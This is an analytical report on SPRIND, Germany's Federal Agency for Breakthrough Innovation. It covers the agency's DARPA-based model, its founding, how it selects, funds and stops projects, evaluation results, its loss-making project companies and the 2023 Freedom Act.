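# SPRIND and the ARPA model: how Germany's breakthrough innovation agency makes high-risk bets

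## The DARPA model and the founding of SPRIND

SPRIND, the Federal Agency for Breakthrough Innovation (Bundesagentur für Sprunginnovationen), is a German public agency in Leipzig that funds the development of new technologies with a high risk of failure. It is a limited company wholly owned by the Federal Republic, with the research ministry acting for the owner. The Franco-German Task Force on Breakthrough Innovation (2026) reported in June 2026 that SPRIND has about 170 staff and over €300 million a year, including money from other ministries. Roughly half the staff work in scientific and technical roles, and the rest do administration or run projects for those other ministries. The task force's figures are probably sound, but its praise for SPRIND deserves some caution because SPRIND's chief executive, Rafael Laguna de la Vera, was its co-chair and it wanted France to set up a similar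 agency.

The agency works on ideas between the first experimental proof that they are feasible and a prototype that is nearly ready for the market. This range covers roughly levels 3 to 7 on the technology readiness scale, which has nine levels and runs from the observation of a basic principle to a system in everyday operation. Many ideas fail at this stage because research funders consider their job done and private investors still find the risk too high.

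SPRIND is modelled on DARPA, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. In research policy, the "ARPA model" (after DARPA's original name) means giving temporary managers wide powers to lead risky, time-limited public research programmes with milestones.

### How DARPA works

The US Defense Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) on 7 February 1958, four months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Its first assignments were space, missile defence and the detection of nuclear tests. Most of the space work soon went to the new civilian agency NASA, and in the early 1960s ARPA moved into smaller technical programmes, including the computing research that led to the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. ARPA was renamed the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) in 1972.

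DARPA's success has been uneven. *The DARPA Model for Transformative Technologies* (Bonvillian, Van Atta and Windham, 2019) describes an agency that changed form several times and was nearly abolished in the late 1960s. Its harshest criticism is of Project AGILE, a secret Vietnam War programme that a deputy director ran with hardly any oversight from the agency's own directors. Any short list of DARPA's principles therefore simplifies its history. The task force nevertheless identifies five lasting features, and other writers on the agency list much the same ones.

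Most of the power lies with about a hundred programme managers. They are scientists and engineers who come from universities and companies for three to five years, so about a quarter of the posts change hands every year. Programme managers start from a technical capability that would be valuable and looks just about achievable, then work backwards to the research it would take. They draft the whole plan, including the technical objectives, measures of progress and budget, and have to convince only two layers of superiors. These superiors still use a list of questions from George Heilmeier, who directed the agency from 1975 to 1977. Programme managers have to explain without jargon what they are trying to do, how it is done today and what the limits of that are, who cares, how much it will cost, and which midterm and final "exams" will show whether it worked.

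A programme typically runs for three to five years on a budget of tens of millions of dollars. The manager often pays several teams to try different technical approaches to the same problem, since nobody knows at the start which will work. DARPA has no laboratories of its own to support, so when a manager stops funding one team, the money can go to a better one.

DARPA's leaders expect many of these bets to fail, and would see a run without failures as a sign of timidity. The failure rate is hard to establish. Bonvillian, in *DARPA and its ARPA-E and IARPA clones* (2018), cites an estimate by the historian Alex Roland that 85 per cent of projects miss their planned goals. But a project that misses its goal can still be worth the money. Assault Breaker, a Cold War project, never produced the complete precision-strike system it aimed for, but it did produce the technology behind a later surveillance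 aircraft and a later missile.

Of all the parts of the DARPA model, outsiders notice the planned handover to users least. DARPA usually stops at a proof of concept, and somebody else has to turn that into a product. Programme managers therefore cultivate possible users while the research is still under way. The Defense Department gives them a great advantage because it is a rich and technically competent customer that can buy the first versions itself. Even so, Bonvillian and colleagues call the handover difficult, because a radically new capability tends to disrupt how the armed services operate.

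The last feature is independence from ordinary administration. DARPA reports to the Secretary of Defense and can hire and contract outside the usual federal rules. Bonvillian compares this arrangement to an island with a bridge. The island keeps the bureaucracy away from the researchers, and the bridge connects them to senior leaders with the money and authority to push a technology through. AGILE was isolated from the bureaucracy but had very little access to such leaders.

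Two races for driverless vehicles illustrate DARPA's method. In 2004 DARPA offered a prize of about €0.9 million for a vehicle that could cross some 240 kilometres of desert on its own. Every entrant failed, but when DARPA held the race again in 2005, five vehicles finished. From 1998 to 2005, the US Department of Transportation spent a substantially larger sum on its Intelligent Vehicle Initiative, mostly through conventional grants and cooperative agreements, and obtained gradual improvements in safety. The Franco-German Task Force on Breakthrough Innovation attributes the difference to a measurable goal, a contest that attracted unusual teams such as university students, and DARPA's tolerance of complete failure in the first race. The comparison is a little unfair, because the department wanted safer cars, not driverless ones. But the point about failure holds, since a funder who judged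 the project on the 2004 result alone would have had good reason to cancel it.

Public research money is more often awarded as grants through peer review. Researchers propose projects of their own choosing, other specialists judge them, and the funder pays for the ones rated highest. The US National Science Foundation supports university research in this way, often with no particular technical goal, and Bonvillian and colleagues see nothing wrong with that because its purpose is to advance general knowledge. But a field that is about to produce a breakthrough may have few publications and few established experts, so a panel that looks for consensus will tend to rank its ideas low. A programme manager can back such an idea on personal conviction, though a great deal then depends on the manager's judgement. The ARPA model therefore emphasises recruiting the right people and being able to stop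 projects they have started.

Roland points out that the case for copying DARPA in another country depends on assuming that the agency has been successful and that the reasons for its success are knowable and repeatable. He sees significant evidence for both assumptions but holds that nobody can prove either. Bonvillian also cautions that DARPA could take its pick of technologists because federal laboratories, universities and large corporate laboratories such as Bell Labs had already produced so many.

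### How Germany came to copy it

The German government worried that inventions for which German institutions had laid the scientific groundwork often reached the market only abroad. Its written answer to the Green group in parliament, *Förderung bahnbrechender Innovationen* (3 July 2018), gave as examples the mp3 standard for compressing audio, vaccines against cervical cancer, and the magnetic effect behind modern computer hard disks. German companies meanwhile concentrated on step-by-step improvements in mature industries, where the risk was low and the return fairly predictable.

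Others looked for the cause in the research system. The liberal FDP group observed in a motion (Deutscher Bundestag, 2018) that the large research organisations each cover one segment of the path from idea to product, with the Max Planck Society in basic research and the Fraunhofer Society in applied research. According to the summary in the Deutscher Bundestag committee paper on the motion, German science seriously lacks breakthrough innovations and instruments for producing them, and an independent agency modelled on DARPA should help.

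Much of the evidence for this diagnosis consisted of well-chosen examples, such as the mp3 player. *Sprunginnovationen* (Cuhls, Edler and Koschatzky 2019), a short study from a Fraunhofer institute, started from the assumption that there was a gap in German support. The assumption was plausible, and the government's experts largely shared it, but examples alone cannot establish how many breakthroughs a country of Germany's size should have.

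Accounts differ on how the idea reached Chancellor Angela Merkel. The newspaper article *Allez hopp!* (Wiarda, 2018) places it in spring 2016, when Martin Stratmann, then president of the Max Planck Society, told her regular "Innovation Dialogue" with scientists and executives about American state agencies and their strange competitions, including the desert race. The task force gives 2016 in one passage and 2017 in another. According to the FDP motion, Stratmann coordinated a group that examined the German funding system from November 2016. Its members came from the Max Planck and Fraunhofer societies, from acatech, the national academy of engineering, and from the companies Boehringer, United Internet and BMW.

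The group's work led to a discussion paper, *Impulse für Sprunginnovationen in Deutschland*, which acatech published in 2018. Stratmann, the innovation economist Dietmar Harhoff and acatech's Henning Kagermann edited it. The paper recommended an agency that could act freely, outside the traditional funding mechanisms. The Commission of Experts for Research and Innovation, which advises the government, also called for an agency that year. In the government's summary of the two sets of proposals, highly competent people from science and business would manage the agency's projects and competitions with a great deal of freedom. By then, the coalition agreement between the Christian Democrats and the Social Democrats had promised new instruments for breakthrough innovation.

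Before settling on a design, officials looked at innovation agencies in the United States, Britain, Switzerland, Sweden and Japan. They took DARPA and its energy counterpart ARPA-E as their main models, according to the Bundesregierung's *Geplante Gründung der Agentur zur Förderung von Sprunginnovationen* (6 November 2018). The government argued that successes such as satellite navigation and speech recognition show how a portfolio can make up for the high risk in each project. This is the right argument for an agency of this kind, but a list of successes cannot settle it without the cost of the failures. Klaus Diepold, a professor of data processing, told Wiarda that nobody can plan disruptive innovation, that a state agency to promote it was a contradiction in terms, and that the government should stop "burning" money on it.

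The government made one large change to the DARPA model from the start by splitting the work between two agencies. SPRIND is the civilian agency, under the research and economics ministries, while a separate cybersecurity agency is under the defence and interior ministries. The split kept SPRIND out of Germany's old dispute over military research, but it also left SPRIND without a defence ministry as a natural customer.

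### What the government promised in 2018

On 29 August 2018, the cabinet decided to found the agency and adopted a paper of key points, *Agentur zur Förderung von Sprunginnovationen* (2018). The paper defines a breakthrough innovation (*Sprunginnovation*, literally "leap innovation") as one with radical technological novelty, a high potential to change markets, or both. The agency was to find such ideas in any field, fund them until they were ready for use, and help bring them to market. The cabinet planned it as a ten-year experiment costing about €1 billion, with at least €151 million for 2019 to 2022. The ten-year total averages about €100 million a year, a third of what SPRIND now has available.

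SPRIND's innovation managers, the counterparts of DARPA's programme managers, were to serve for at most five or six years. They would propose a problem, look for the teams best able to solve it, award the money and check progress against milestones. The plan allowed them to fund rival solutions at the same time and drop unpromising ones early. But it gave them somewhat less power than DARPA's programme managers. Larger awards needed the consent of the agency's management, and an innovation manager could only propose ending a project to management.

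To make this work, the cabinet held out several freedoms:

- **Money.** The agency would handle its funds with the flexibility of a global budget, meaning that it could carry unspent money into later years and shift it between purposes.
- **Staff.** Special employment rules would let it recruit quickly from business and from abroad, and pay what the work demanded without asking anyone outside for approval.
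- **Contracts.** It would use the available leeway in procurement law and award small contracts directly.
- **Grants.** The state would give it the legal power to issue grant decisions itself.

The limited company was meant to help with this. An organisational study had found the form suitable and economical, and according to the Franco-German Task Force on Breakthrough Innovation, the founders also wanted to escape the rigidity of public administration. But a company's owner can give it instructions, and the federal budget code (Bundeshaushaltsordnung) allows the state to take part in founding a private-law company only if it secures appropriate influence over it. When the Greens asked why two ministries should oversee an agency that needed independence, the federal government replied that independence had been a factor in DARPA's success and that the budget code required federal influence.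 The key points therefore provided for a supervisory board with members from three ministries, including the finance ministry, and for the ministries to discuss the agency's topics.

Parliament wanted some control too. Manja Schüle, a Social Democrat who worked on research policy, agreed that the agency needed flexibility, but insisted that it must always be possible to justify and check the use of public money. Wiarda wondered whether parliament and the public would tolerate nine out of ten flagship projects failing to produce a breakthrough, and whether the federal auditors would let the managers run their budgets without interfering.

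EU law also limited how the agency could fund young companies, because it restricts state aid, meaning public support to firms when that support may distort competition. The key points included a promise to comply with these rules. When asked in November 2018 whether it foresaw problems with state aid, the German government replied in one sentence that it did not.

Founding the agency took longer than planned. In July 2018 the government planned to set it up by the end of that year, but by September the target was early 2019. The company was founded in December 2019, and the Freedom Act, which loosened many of its original constraints, followed four years later.

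## How SPRIND chooses, funds and stops projects

Innovation managers at SPRIND can scout for projects and propose them, but they cannot approve funding themselves. Their proposals go through the same checks as ideas sent in by outsiders, and a committee votes on whether to fund them. Most of what is publicly known about these steps comes from an evaluation that the Fraunhofer institute ISI, the consultancy Technopolis and a law firm carried out for the research ministry in 2023 and 2024. The government released the full evaluation in June 2026 with its answers to parliamentary questions (Bundestag, *Bundesagentur für Sprunginnovationen*, 2026).

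SPRIND calls the committee the "Board of Trüffelschwein", after the pigs that sniff out truffles. Its members are the managing directors and the innovation managers. A simple majority is enough, although every majority had been larger than that up to the time of the evaluation. *Internationale benchmark van gecoördineerde onderzoeksprogramma's* (2026), Renaissance Philanthropy's comparison of six ARPA-type agencies for the Dutch government, warns that such agencies fall back into ordinary grant-making when committees take over the decisions. The warning applies only partly to SPRIND, because the people who vote are mostly the innovation managers themselves. But an innovation manager still cannot act on a conviction that colleagues do not share, which the ARPA model is meant to allow.

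An outside jury picks the teams in a Challenge. SPRIND's supervisory board has to approve each new Challenge, and until at least spring 2024 it also had to approve each project company. The board has members from the three ministries, two members from parliament, and up to five from science, business and other parts of society. The federal government, as owner, can overrule the board or decide in its place, but it told parliament that it had never done so.

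### From proposal to contract

Anyone can send SPRIND an idea at any time. Applicants describe the project and answer 15 questions on a short web form. An analyst then rejects unsuitable proposals and assesses the rest for breakthrough potential, with help from outside experts if nobody at SPRIND knows the field well enough. The government lists nine selection criteria: disruptive potential, type of innovation, economic impact, economic risk, social implications, competition, technical risk, stage of development and quality of the team. It gives no weights for them, so it is hard to tell how SPRIND would rank an excellent team with a doubtful market against a weaker team with a good one.

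The analysts and innovation managers discuss the proposals in a joint call and make a recommendation to the committee. The managing directors also look at the proposals that nobody recommended.

Applicants usually hear back within a few weeks. In 2022 and 2023, a proposal took 2.2 months to reach the committee, about half as long as in the two years before, and successful applicants then waited another 3.4 months for a contract. Applicants interviewed by the evaluators found the process quick and unbureaucratic. The number of proposals rose from 447 in 2024 to 686 in 2025. At the end of May 2026, SPRIND had not started on 14 of the 224 proposals it had received in the last quarter of 2025.

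A successful proposal normally leads to a validation contract, which pays for a test of whether the idea has breakthrough potential. The work may be a feasibility study, a proof of concept or a market analysis, and usually takes six to nine months. SPRIND keeps the price below the threshold at which EU law requires a Europe-wide tender for services, which was €221,000 in 2024, because in a tender another bidder might win the contract to test the applicant's idea.

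The contractor must deliver interim and final reports but can depart from the original plan and does not have to succeed. By autumn 2024 SPRIND had received about 2,100 proposals and awarded 90 validation contracts, roughly one for every 23 proposals.

After validation, SPRIND decides whether to fund a project further. Until the end of 2023 this meant founding a project company, and since the Freedom Act it can also mean buying shares or giving a loan or grant. SPRIND is not supposed to provide this funding if private investors are willing to. Some founders told the evaluators that their SPRIND contract had helped them reach investors because their project now counted as "SPRIND-approved".

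### Challenges and pre-commercial procurement

SPRIND uses validation contracts to respond to other people's ideas, but in a Challenge it sets the goal itself. The topics come from a collection of suggestions, many of which staff drew from earlier proposals. Ministries have also begun to commission Challenges, though SPRIND can decline. Once the committee approves a topic, staff work out the details with future jurors and mentors, then take the plan to the supervisory board.

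The call for each Challenge is open for six to eight weeks to teams from the EU, the European Free Trade Association, Britain and Israel. Between 2020 and 2023 each Challenge drew 20 to 70 applications. SPRIND's staff shortlist teams, which present their ideas to a jury of about six people from research, industry and venture capital. The jury decides straight after the presentations, usually no more than three weeks after the deadline, and the winners have a signed contract within days. Most Challenges have two or three stages. At the end of each stage, the remaining teams report their results and present again, and the jury decides who goes on.

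This speed is possible because SPRIND buys research instead of subsidising it. It originally planned to run Challenges with grants, but grant recipients have to account for their spending with lists and original receipts, and many start-ups struggle with the paperwork. SPRIND instead chose pre-commercial procurement, an EU purchasing route dating from 2007. It lets a public body buy research and development in phases from several competing suppliers when the market does not yet offer what it needs.

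The teams can spend the money largely as they see fit, and have to report on progress only at the end of each stage. SPRIND can inspect their documents, but its main control is to quickly stop funding teams that miss their targets. It does not need the research ministry's consent or an outside agency to administer the money. The main difficulty has been at universities, where legal departments were often unfamiliar with this kind of contract and held up their teams with questions.

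Teams in a Challenge generally keep their intellectual property. In return, SPRIND can demand a free, irrevocable and non-exclusive licence to use the results, along with any older rights of the team that it needs to use them. It gains further rights if the team goes bankrupt or does not commercialise the results. These terms follow European Commission rules. Renaissance Philanthropy describes the licence as one of the safeguards that help SPRIND comply with state aid law, presumably because the state gets something for its money. Letting teams keep their intellectual property also makes commercial sense, since few investors would want a start-up whose central patent belonged to the government.

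The government is less clear about validation contracts. It says that the rights go to the contractors, but also that SPRIND receives any intellectual property that arises during the validation.

### The antivirals Challenge

SPRIND's first Challenge began in November 2021, during the Covid pandemic. Its goal was to find new approaches to broad-spectrum antivirals, drugs that work against many viruses and so could help against a new one. This is a good subject for a public agency because no company can count on customers for a drug against a pandemic that has not happened yet.

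The Challenge had three stages, and SPRIND announced the winners in 2024. SPRIND's competitions averaged nine teams each in 2021. Renaissance Philanthropy describes an unnamed example Challenge in which each team receives about €0.7 million in the first year, €1.5 million in the second and €2.5 million in the third. These sums would fit this three-stage Challenge, but they may not be from it. A team that lasted all three years would receive about €4.7 million, more than half of it in the final year. If the jury dropped a team after one year, SPRIND would have spent only about €0.7 million on it.

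Selection in the antivirals Challenge went less smoothly than in later Challenges. Many of the experts SPRIND wanted as jurors were busy with pandemic research. In the evaluators' later survey, participants gave the transparency of the selection, the jury's feedback and the jury's composition an average of only three points out of five. Some of the complaints in the survey and interviews, across all the Challenges, concerned individual jurors. The survey included teams the jury had dropped, who would be expected to be less happy, but it did so for every Challenge, so their inclusion does not explain why this one scored lower. The evaluators attributed the later improvement to experience.

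One participant, the Bavarian biotechnology company CPTx, raised about €26 million in 2024 to develop its antiviral technology. SPRIND and the investment firm Blueyard Capital led the round. The evaluators cite it as a successful case of public money attracting private money, although the €26 million includes SPRIND's investment, other public funds and payments from the Challenge.

New technology alone does not create a market, so SPRIND has also worked on demand. It has promoted an advance market commitment, in which governments or other buyers promise to buy or subsidise a product once someone has developed it. SPRIND did well in a competition at the University of Chicago with its work on this market failure.

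Reverion, a spin-off from the Technical University of Munich that develops reversible power plants, was one of four finalists in a later Challenge on long-duration energy storage and received €3 million in total. In September 2024 it announced that it had raised US$62 million from investors and public programmes. SPRIND had negotiated to join the round but withdrew because so many others wanted to invest.

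In 2024, SPRIND's staff still saw a lack of expertise in artificial intelligence. The agency has since moved into the field. Its competition "Next Frontier AI Concepts" accounted for 0.12 per cent of the funding SPRIND had committed by April 2026, compared with 2.96 per cent for antivirals. Either the competition is small or SPRIND had yet to commit most of the money for it.

### What the evaluators found

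The evaluation ran from August 2023 to December 2024. The evaluators studied internal documents, interviewed people inside and outside SPRIND, and surveyed staff and Challenge participants. By then SPRIND had started nine Challenges with 77 teams, including four shorter competitions called *Funken* ("sparks"). The published summary, *Evaluation der SPRIND GmbH* (Berghäuser, Stolz and colleagues, 2025), found validation contracts and Challenges effective, but project companies rather unsuitable.

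Of the 56 participants who gave usable survey answers, 96 per cent considered Challenges a good way to support breakthrough innovation. More than 70 per cent said their technology had matured as a result. About half said they had become more attractive to private investors, and fewer than 40 per cent had found new development partners or customers. About 28 per cent thought their Challenge's goal was unrealistic in the time available. The evaluators accepted this because ambitious goals are part of the method, but they advised SPRIND to ensure that teams could at least reach the targets for each stage.

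These results are better evidence about how SPRIND works than about what it achieves. People funded by an agency tend to approve of how it gives out money, and the evaluators suspected a positive bias. Of the 41 people on their interview list, 16 worked for SPRIND. Fraunhofer ISI was also SPRIND's partner in a pilot programme on intellectual property transfer, so it was not a complete outsider. Most importantly, the ministry had not asked for an assessment of individual projects, and the evaluators did not examine whether any of them was a breakthrough.

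### How often SPRIND stops

By 30 April 2026 SPRIND had funded 314 projects. It gave 172 of them (55 per cent) no further money after concluding that the innovation could not realise its disruptive potential. This looks like a healthy willingness to stop projects.

SPRIND has ended funding early for only three projects outside the Challenges: the vehicle company ARX Landsysteme, EMROD and Future Drive. The government cited missed milestones and unfulfilled contractual obligations. All three continued without SPRIND.

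SPRIND usually stops a project by letting its contract run out. That is sensible for a validation contract, which is short and costs at most a little over €200,000. But letting contracts expire is much weaker evidence that SPRIND can stop a large project, with employees and a public profile, halfway through. The Challenges offer better evidence because the jury has to drop teams at every stage, and nobody at SPRIND can postpone the decision.

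The figures on private capital come from SPRIND's December 2025 survey of 235 project teams, 162 of which replied. Half of the respondents had revenue, which totalled about €71 million in 2025. On average, the teams reported raising €2.80 of private capital for every euro of public money since SPRIND began funding them.

This is encouraging, but it does not show that SPRIND caused the investment. Its staff look for strong teams with good prospects, and some of these would have found investors anyway. Failed teams may also have been less likely to reply, and a few large financing rounds could account for most of the average.

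### The dispute over returns

In parliamentary questions in 2026, the AfD, a right-wing opposition party, asked what taxpayers had got from SPRIND in income, profits, jobs and return on investment. The government replied that SPRIND had earned €250,215.70 of its own since 2019, all from a University of Chicago competition, apparently the one on antivirals.

That is a tiny sum compared with SPRIND's 2024 budget of about €220 million, but it is a poor measure of the agency's value. SPRIND leaves most of the intellectual property with the teams, and it could not buy shares in existing companies until the Freedom Act. Any benefits so far would therefore have gone to the companies and their customers. Also, about half of the funding has gone to energy and medicine, where development takes a long time.

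The government has not calculated a return on investment. It argued that methods such as net present value mainly capture short-term effects and would underestimate innovations that take many years to pay off. This is a weak objection, because net present value can include income from the distant future if someone is willing to forecast it. Elsewhere in its answers, the government made the better point that reliable forecasts are usually impossible for such early-stage technologies.

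When the government was asked whether it had estimated the economic benefits, it said that research on innovation left no doubt about its approach. That is too confident, because Roland is cautious about copying DARPA.

SPRIND's defenders say it should be judged by its whole portfolio, an argument the government made in 2018. The Franco-German Task Force on Breakthrough Innovation recommends the same approach for a French agency, and suggests judging a new agency at first by its procedures, its recruits and how quickly it pays out money. The evaluators similarly thought a Challenge could be worthwhile even if no team reached the goal.

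In principle they are right. But a portfolio still needs accounts. Venture capital funds also expect most of their investments to fail, and they still calculate a return for the fund as a whole. The government refused to publish what SPRIND had paid to each company, citing trade secrets, and many older contracts did not oblige companies to report their revenue after the funding ended. The targets that SPRIND reports to its supervisory board mostly measure activity:

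| Indicator | Target | Last quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| New proposals | 100 per quarter | 224 |
| Share of planned proposals processed | 80% | 63.8% |
| Share of proposals with breakthrough potential | 3% | 16.7% |
| Contracts signed, as a share of the projects SPRIND wanted to fund | 80% | 64.2% |

The share in the third row was 4.4 per cent in 2024 and then almost quadrupled, far exceeding the target. The evaluators had warned that a fixed target could tempt staff to see breakthrough potential where there was little. Applicants may have become better or SPRIND may have become more generous, but the indicator does not show which.

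Comparing the projects SPRIND funded with those it narrowly rejected would give better evidence. If the rejected projects raised as much private capital and brought as many products to market, SPRIND's money and judgement would be adding little. It would also be a bad sign if the projects it stopped did as well as those it continued. The three that carried on without SPRIND are too few to show this, but the 172 that received no further money would make a useful sample.

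The portfolio argument also needs a deadline, or no result could count against it. The first Challenges ended only in 2024, so it would be unfair to expect a major success already. But if by the mid-2030s none of SPRIND's technologies is in wide use, and no company has grown large enough to make up for the failures, it will be hard to maintain that the portfolio has worked. Contracts signed since the beginning of 2026 require companies to keep reporting after their funding ends, which will help in comparing them with rejected applicants. The rejected applicants have no similar obligation, so someone would have to contact them to find out how they had fared.

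## Project companies and the German rules that held them back

Until the end of 2023, SPRIND could put large sums into a validated idea only by founding a limited company for the project. SPRIND kept all the shares, and the federal government lent the company money. SPRIND had 14 of these project companies by the 2023–24 evaluation. The arrangement was cumbersome for an agency that the cabinet had promised so much flexibility, and it resulted partly from the federal auditors' advice.

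### The auditors' advice

In October 2018, two months after the cabinet decided to found the agency, the Federal Audit Office (Bundesrechnungshof) sent parliament's budget committee a critical report on the plan. Laguna de la Vera (2023), in *Sachverständigenanhörung im Ausschuss für Bildung, Forschung und Technikfolgenabschätzung*, quotes two of its recommendations: research close to application should in principle receive repayable funding, and the agency and its projects should be funded from the federal budget as transparently as possible. The second recommendation ruled out the special fund the cabinet had been considering.

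The auditors had reasons for this. A special fund can hold money for years without a fresh vote in parliament, and it seems fair that a company that profits from publicly funded research should pay the public back. But loans are a bad way to fund this kind of research. Most projects will probably fail and repay nothing, and any that succeeds will carry a large debt just when it needs investors.

According to Laguna, the wholly owned company with a repayable loan came about because the research and economics ministries applied the recommendations directly. He had an interest in blaming the rules, but the Commission of Experts for Research and Innovation gave a compatible explanation. It wrote in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Anlagenkonvolut zum Wortprotokoll der 58. Sitzung* (2023), a collection of experts' statements, that SPRIND had to move projects into subsidiaries so that the projects could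 receive federal funding.

In January 2020, Laguna asked the research ministry to return to what the cabinet had decided. He later told parliament that the ministry said he could either spend two or three years getting a law passed and do nothing in the meantime, or start with the means he had, which he chose to do.

### How a project company worked

SPRIND applied to the ministries for the loan, helped the company with the paperwork and developed its patent and marketing strategy. Laguna put the funding at €20 million to €80 million per company over five years.

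The oldest project company in SPRIND's accounts for 2024 is beventum, which does research on high-altitude wind turbines. It entered the Leipzig commercial register on 29 December 2020 with €25,000 of share capital, all of it from SPRIND, and started work in 2021. A loan finances it for the length of the project. It lost €3.1 million in 2024, and by the end of that year its debts exceeded its assets by €11.8 million.

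These losses do not mean that the project is failing. A company that does research and has nothing to sell loses roughly what it spends, and if it lives on a loan, its debts grow every year. The other project companies were in the same position:

| Company | Founded | Loss in 2024 (€ million) | Debts minus assets, end of 2024 (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| beventum | December 2020 | 3.1 | 11.8 |
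| MicroBubbles | May 2021 | 7.1 | 13.1 |
| PRInnovation | June 2021 | 19.2 | 49.4 |
| VIAHOLO | September 2021 | 3.5 | 13.5 |
| Nanogami | March 2022 | 4.9 | 8.4 |
| Pleodat | July 2022 | 3.0 | 6.3 |
| FabuLens | February 2023 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| BiconY Therapeutics | May 2023 | 4.8 | 5.1 |
| MemLog | July 2023 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Pulsed Light Technologies | July 2023 | 9.5 | 10.0 |
| necona | July 2023 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
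| Plectonic Logibody | February 2024 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

Together these 12 companies lost about €68 million in 2024, more than a quarter of it at PRInnovation.

A thirteenth company, Analog Intelligence, which SPRIND founded in June 2021, ceased operations in 2022. In 2024 SPRIND reused the empty company, moving it to Berlin, renaming it the Sovereign Tech Agency and giving it the Sovereign Tech Fund, a project that supports open-source software. The accounts list only 13 companies, so one of the 14 had apparently gone by the end of 2024.

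Full federal ownership first caused trouble with the inventors. Many had already put private money into their idea, often through their own company, and the work then moved to a second company in which they held no shares. In its draft of the Freedom Act, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes über die Arbeitsweise der Bundesagentur für Sprunginnovationen* (2023), the federal government conceded that inventors complained of having too little influence. It added that running two companies side by side cost time and money and often required complicated contracts on matters such as intellectual property.

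Private investors had little reason to join either, because each company came with a large debt to the state, founders without a stake, and public-sector rules on pay and spending. Laguna told parliament in November 2023 that SPRIND had not yet been able to raise private capital for its companies. He wanted to get rid of most of them.

### The legal limits

Section 65 of the federal budget code required the federal government to have appropriate influence over both SPRIND and its subsidiaries. Uwe Cantner, who chaired the Commission of Experts, thought the section suited utilities and the companies of research institutes but not start-ups. He asked members of parliament whether they would want to sit on 100 supervisory boards if SPRIND had to found 100 companies.

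The annual budget caused a different problem. Both SPRIND and its project companies received money in yearly instalments and had to spend it within the year, although nobody can schedule a risky research project that precisely. If a prototype was six months late, the money for the next step could lapse, and SPRIND might have to take money from another project to replace it. Parliament usually passed the budget only in November, so SPRIND could not make firm plans for the next year until then. In 2023, 20 per cent of its funds were also frozen.

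A rule called the *Besserstellungsverbot*, or ban on better treatment, limited what SPRIND and its project companies could pay. Organisations that depend on federal grants may not pay their staff more than comparable federal employees. The rule stops grant recipients from being generous with public money, but public-sector pay scales reward long service, and neither SPRIND nor its companies could offer permanent jobs. The government had already exempted the scientific managing directors of the project companies, but it admitted that in important cases SPRIND and its companies still could not recruit the specialists they needed.

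The ministries also had to approve the funding for each project. According to the Commission of Experts, SPRIND had to coordinate its projects with at least six units in three ministries, plus others depending on the subject. Each unit could delay a project without being responsible for its result, though an official who knew the subject might well spot a bad project.

Procurement law was less of an obstacle, because SPRIND had designed its validation contracts and Challenges to comply with it. But these worked only for contracting research and gave SPRIND no way to invest in an existing company.

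State aid law also limits such investments, but a state investor can usually avoid those limits by investing on terms that a private investor would accept. This is easier when private investors invest alongside it, but the project companies had none.

Laguna, who was campaigning for a change in the law, estimated in 2022 that SPRIND lost about two thirds of the potential projects interested in its funding because of these restrictions. The government largely agreed with him about the obstacles, so the dispute in 2023 was mainly about how far to loosen the rules.

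### The hearing of November 2023

The research committee questioned eight experts about the draft on 8 November 2023. According to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 58. Sitzung* (2023), almost everyone wanted SPRIND to have more freedom than the government had proposed, and a member of the governing FDP remarked that such unanimity was rare in that room.

Michael Bruno Klein, who represented an association of industrial research groups, went furthest, proposing to give Laguna complete freedom for ten years and then review the results. Rainer Kattel of University College London also supported the bill but asked how SPRIND would remain accountable. He wanted to tie the agency to the goals of the government's research strategy and judge it by its contribution to them, not by its profits.

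The panel's makeup makes its agreement less impressive. Laguna was one of the eight panelists, and another was a venture capitalist who hoped to invest alongside SPRIND. Ralf Lindner of Fraunhofer ISI declined to comment on many of the disputed points because his institute was evaluating the agency. Nobody from the Federal Audit Office or the finance ministry was on the panel to defend the controls.

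The BVMW, an association of small and medium-sized businesses, set out its position in *Gesetz zur Befreiung der Bundesagentur für Sprunginnovationen (SPRIND)* (2025), which appears in parliament's lobby register. It welcomed the attempt to speed up funding, but wanted the law to require transparent procedures and selection criteria, regular checks on spending and a state aid review. It considered controls essential because of SPRIND's "immense" budget, and complained that the bill provided for neither controls nor transparency.

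The BVMW's criticism of the controls was exaggerated, since the bill provided for ministry supervision, audits and an evaluation. It had a better case on transparency, because the bill did not require SPRIND to publish its selection criteria.

### What the Freedom Act provides

A week after the hearing, the committee amended the bill. The governing parties and the Christian Democrats voted for it, while the AfD and the Left abstained. The Act came into force on 30 December 2023. Its official text is *SPRIND-Freiheitsgesetz* (2023), Federal Law Gazette 2023 I No. 415.

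**Funding tasks.** Section 1 entrusts SPRIND with finding, validating and funding potential breakthrough innovations. The legal term is *Beleihung*, which means that the state lets a private-law body exercise public authority. SPRIND can now issue grant decisions in its own name, as the cabinet had promised in 2018. Parliament added the aim of creating value "particularly in Germany and Europe". The committee explained that SPRIND could still buy shares in companies from outside Europe and leave intellectual property with the companies it funds.

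The same section allows SPRIND to buy and sell shares, give loans and grants, and commission research. The loans can be convertible into shares. SPRIND can therefore support a company that its founders already own, without setting up a second one.

Under section 4, SPRIND no longer needs approval under the budget code to found a project company or to buy up to 25 per cent of another company. Larger stakes still need the finance ministry's consent. The draft gave the ministry three months to decide, and treated silence as consent only for investments of up to €10 million. Franziska Teubert of the German start-up association told the committee that an investor who needed three months would be out of almost any deal. The final text gives the ministry four weeks to object, whatever the sum. If it objects, it must decide within three months of receiving the complete application. Missing either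 deadline counts as consent.

Section 5 lets SPRIND exceed public pay limits for "compelling reasons", both for its own staff and at companies in which it holds shares. Private companies that receive its grants or loans can be exempted for the first five years of funding. The draft had allowed only two years, after which a company might have had to cut salaries in the middle of a project. According to the federal government, SPRIND's exemptions follow a staffing plan that the supervisory board and the government, as owner, must both approve.

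Section 3 allows the budget to let SPRIND carry over up to 30 per cent of its money for breakthrough innovation beyond the end of the year. If this had applied to its whole 2024 budget of about €220 million, SPRIND could have carried over at most €66 million. It is not entitled to the full 30 per cent, so it still depends on what parliament grants each year. Cantner did not understand how the government had arrived at the figure. The government said SPRIND would not need more if it planned its spending properly.

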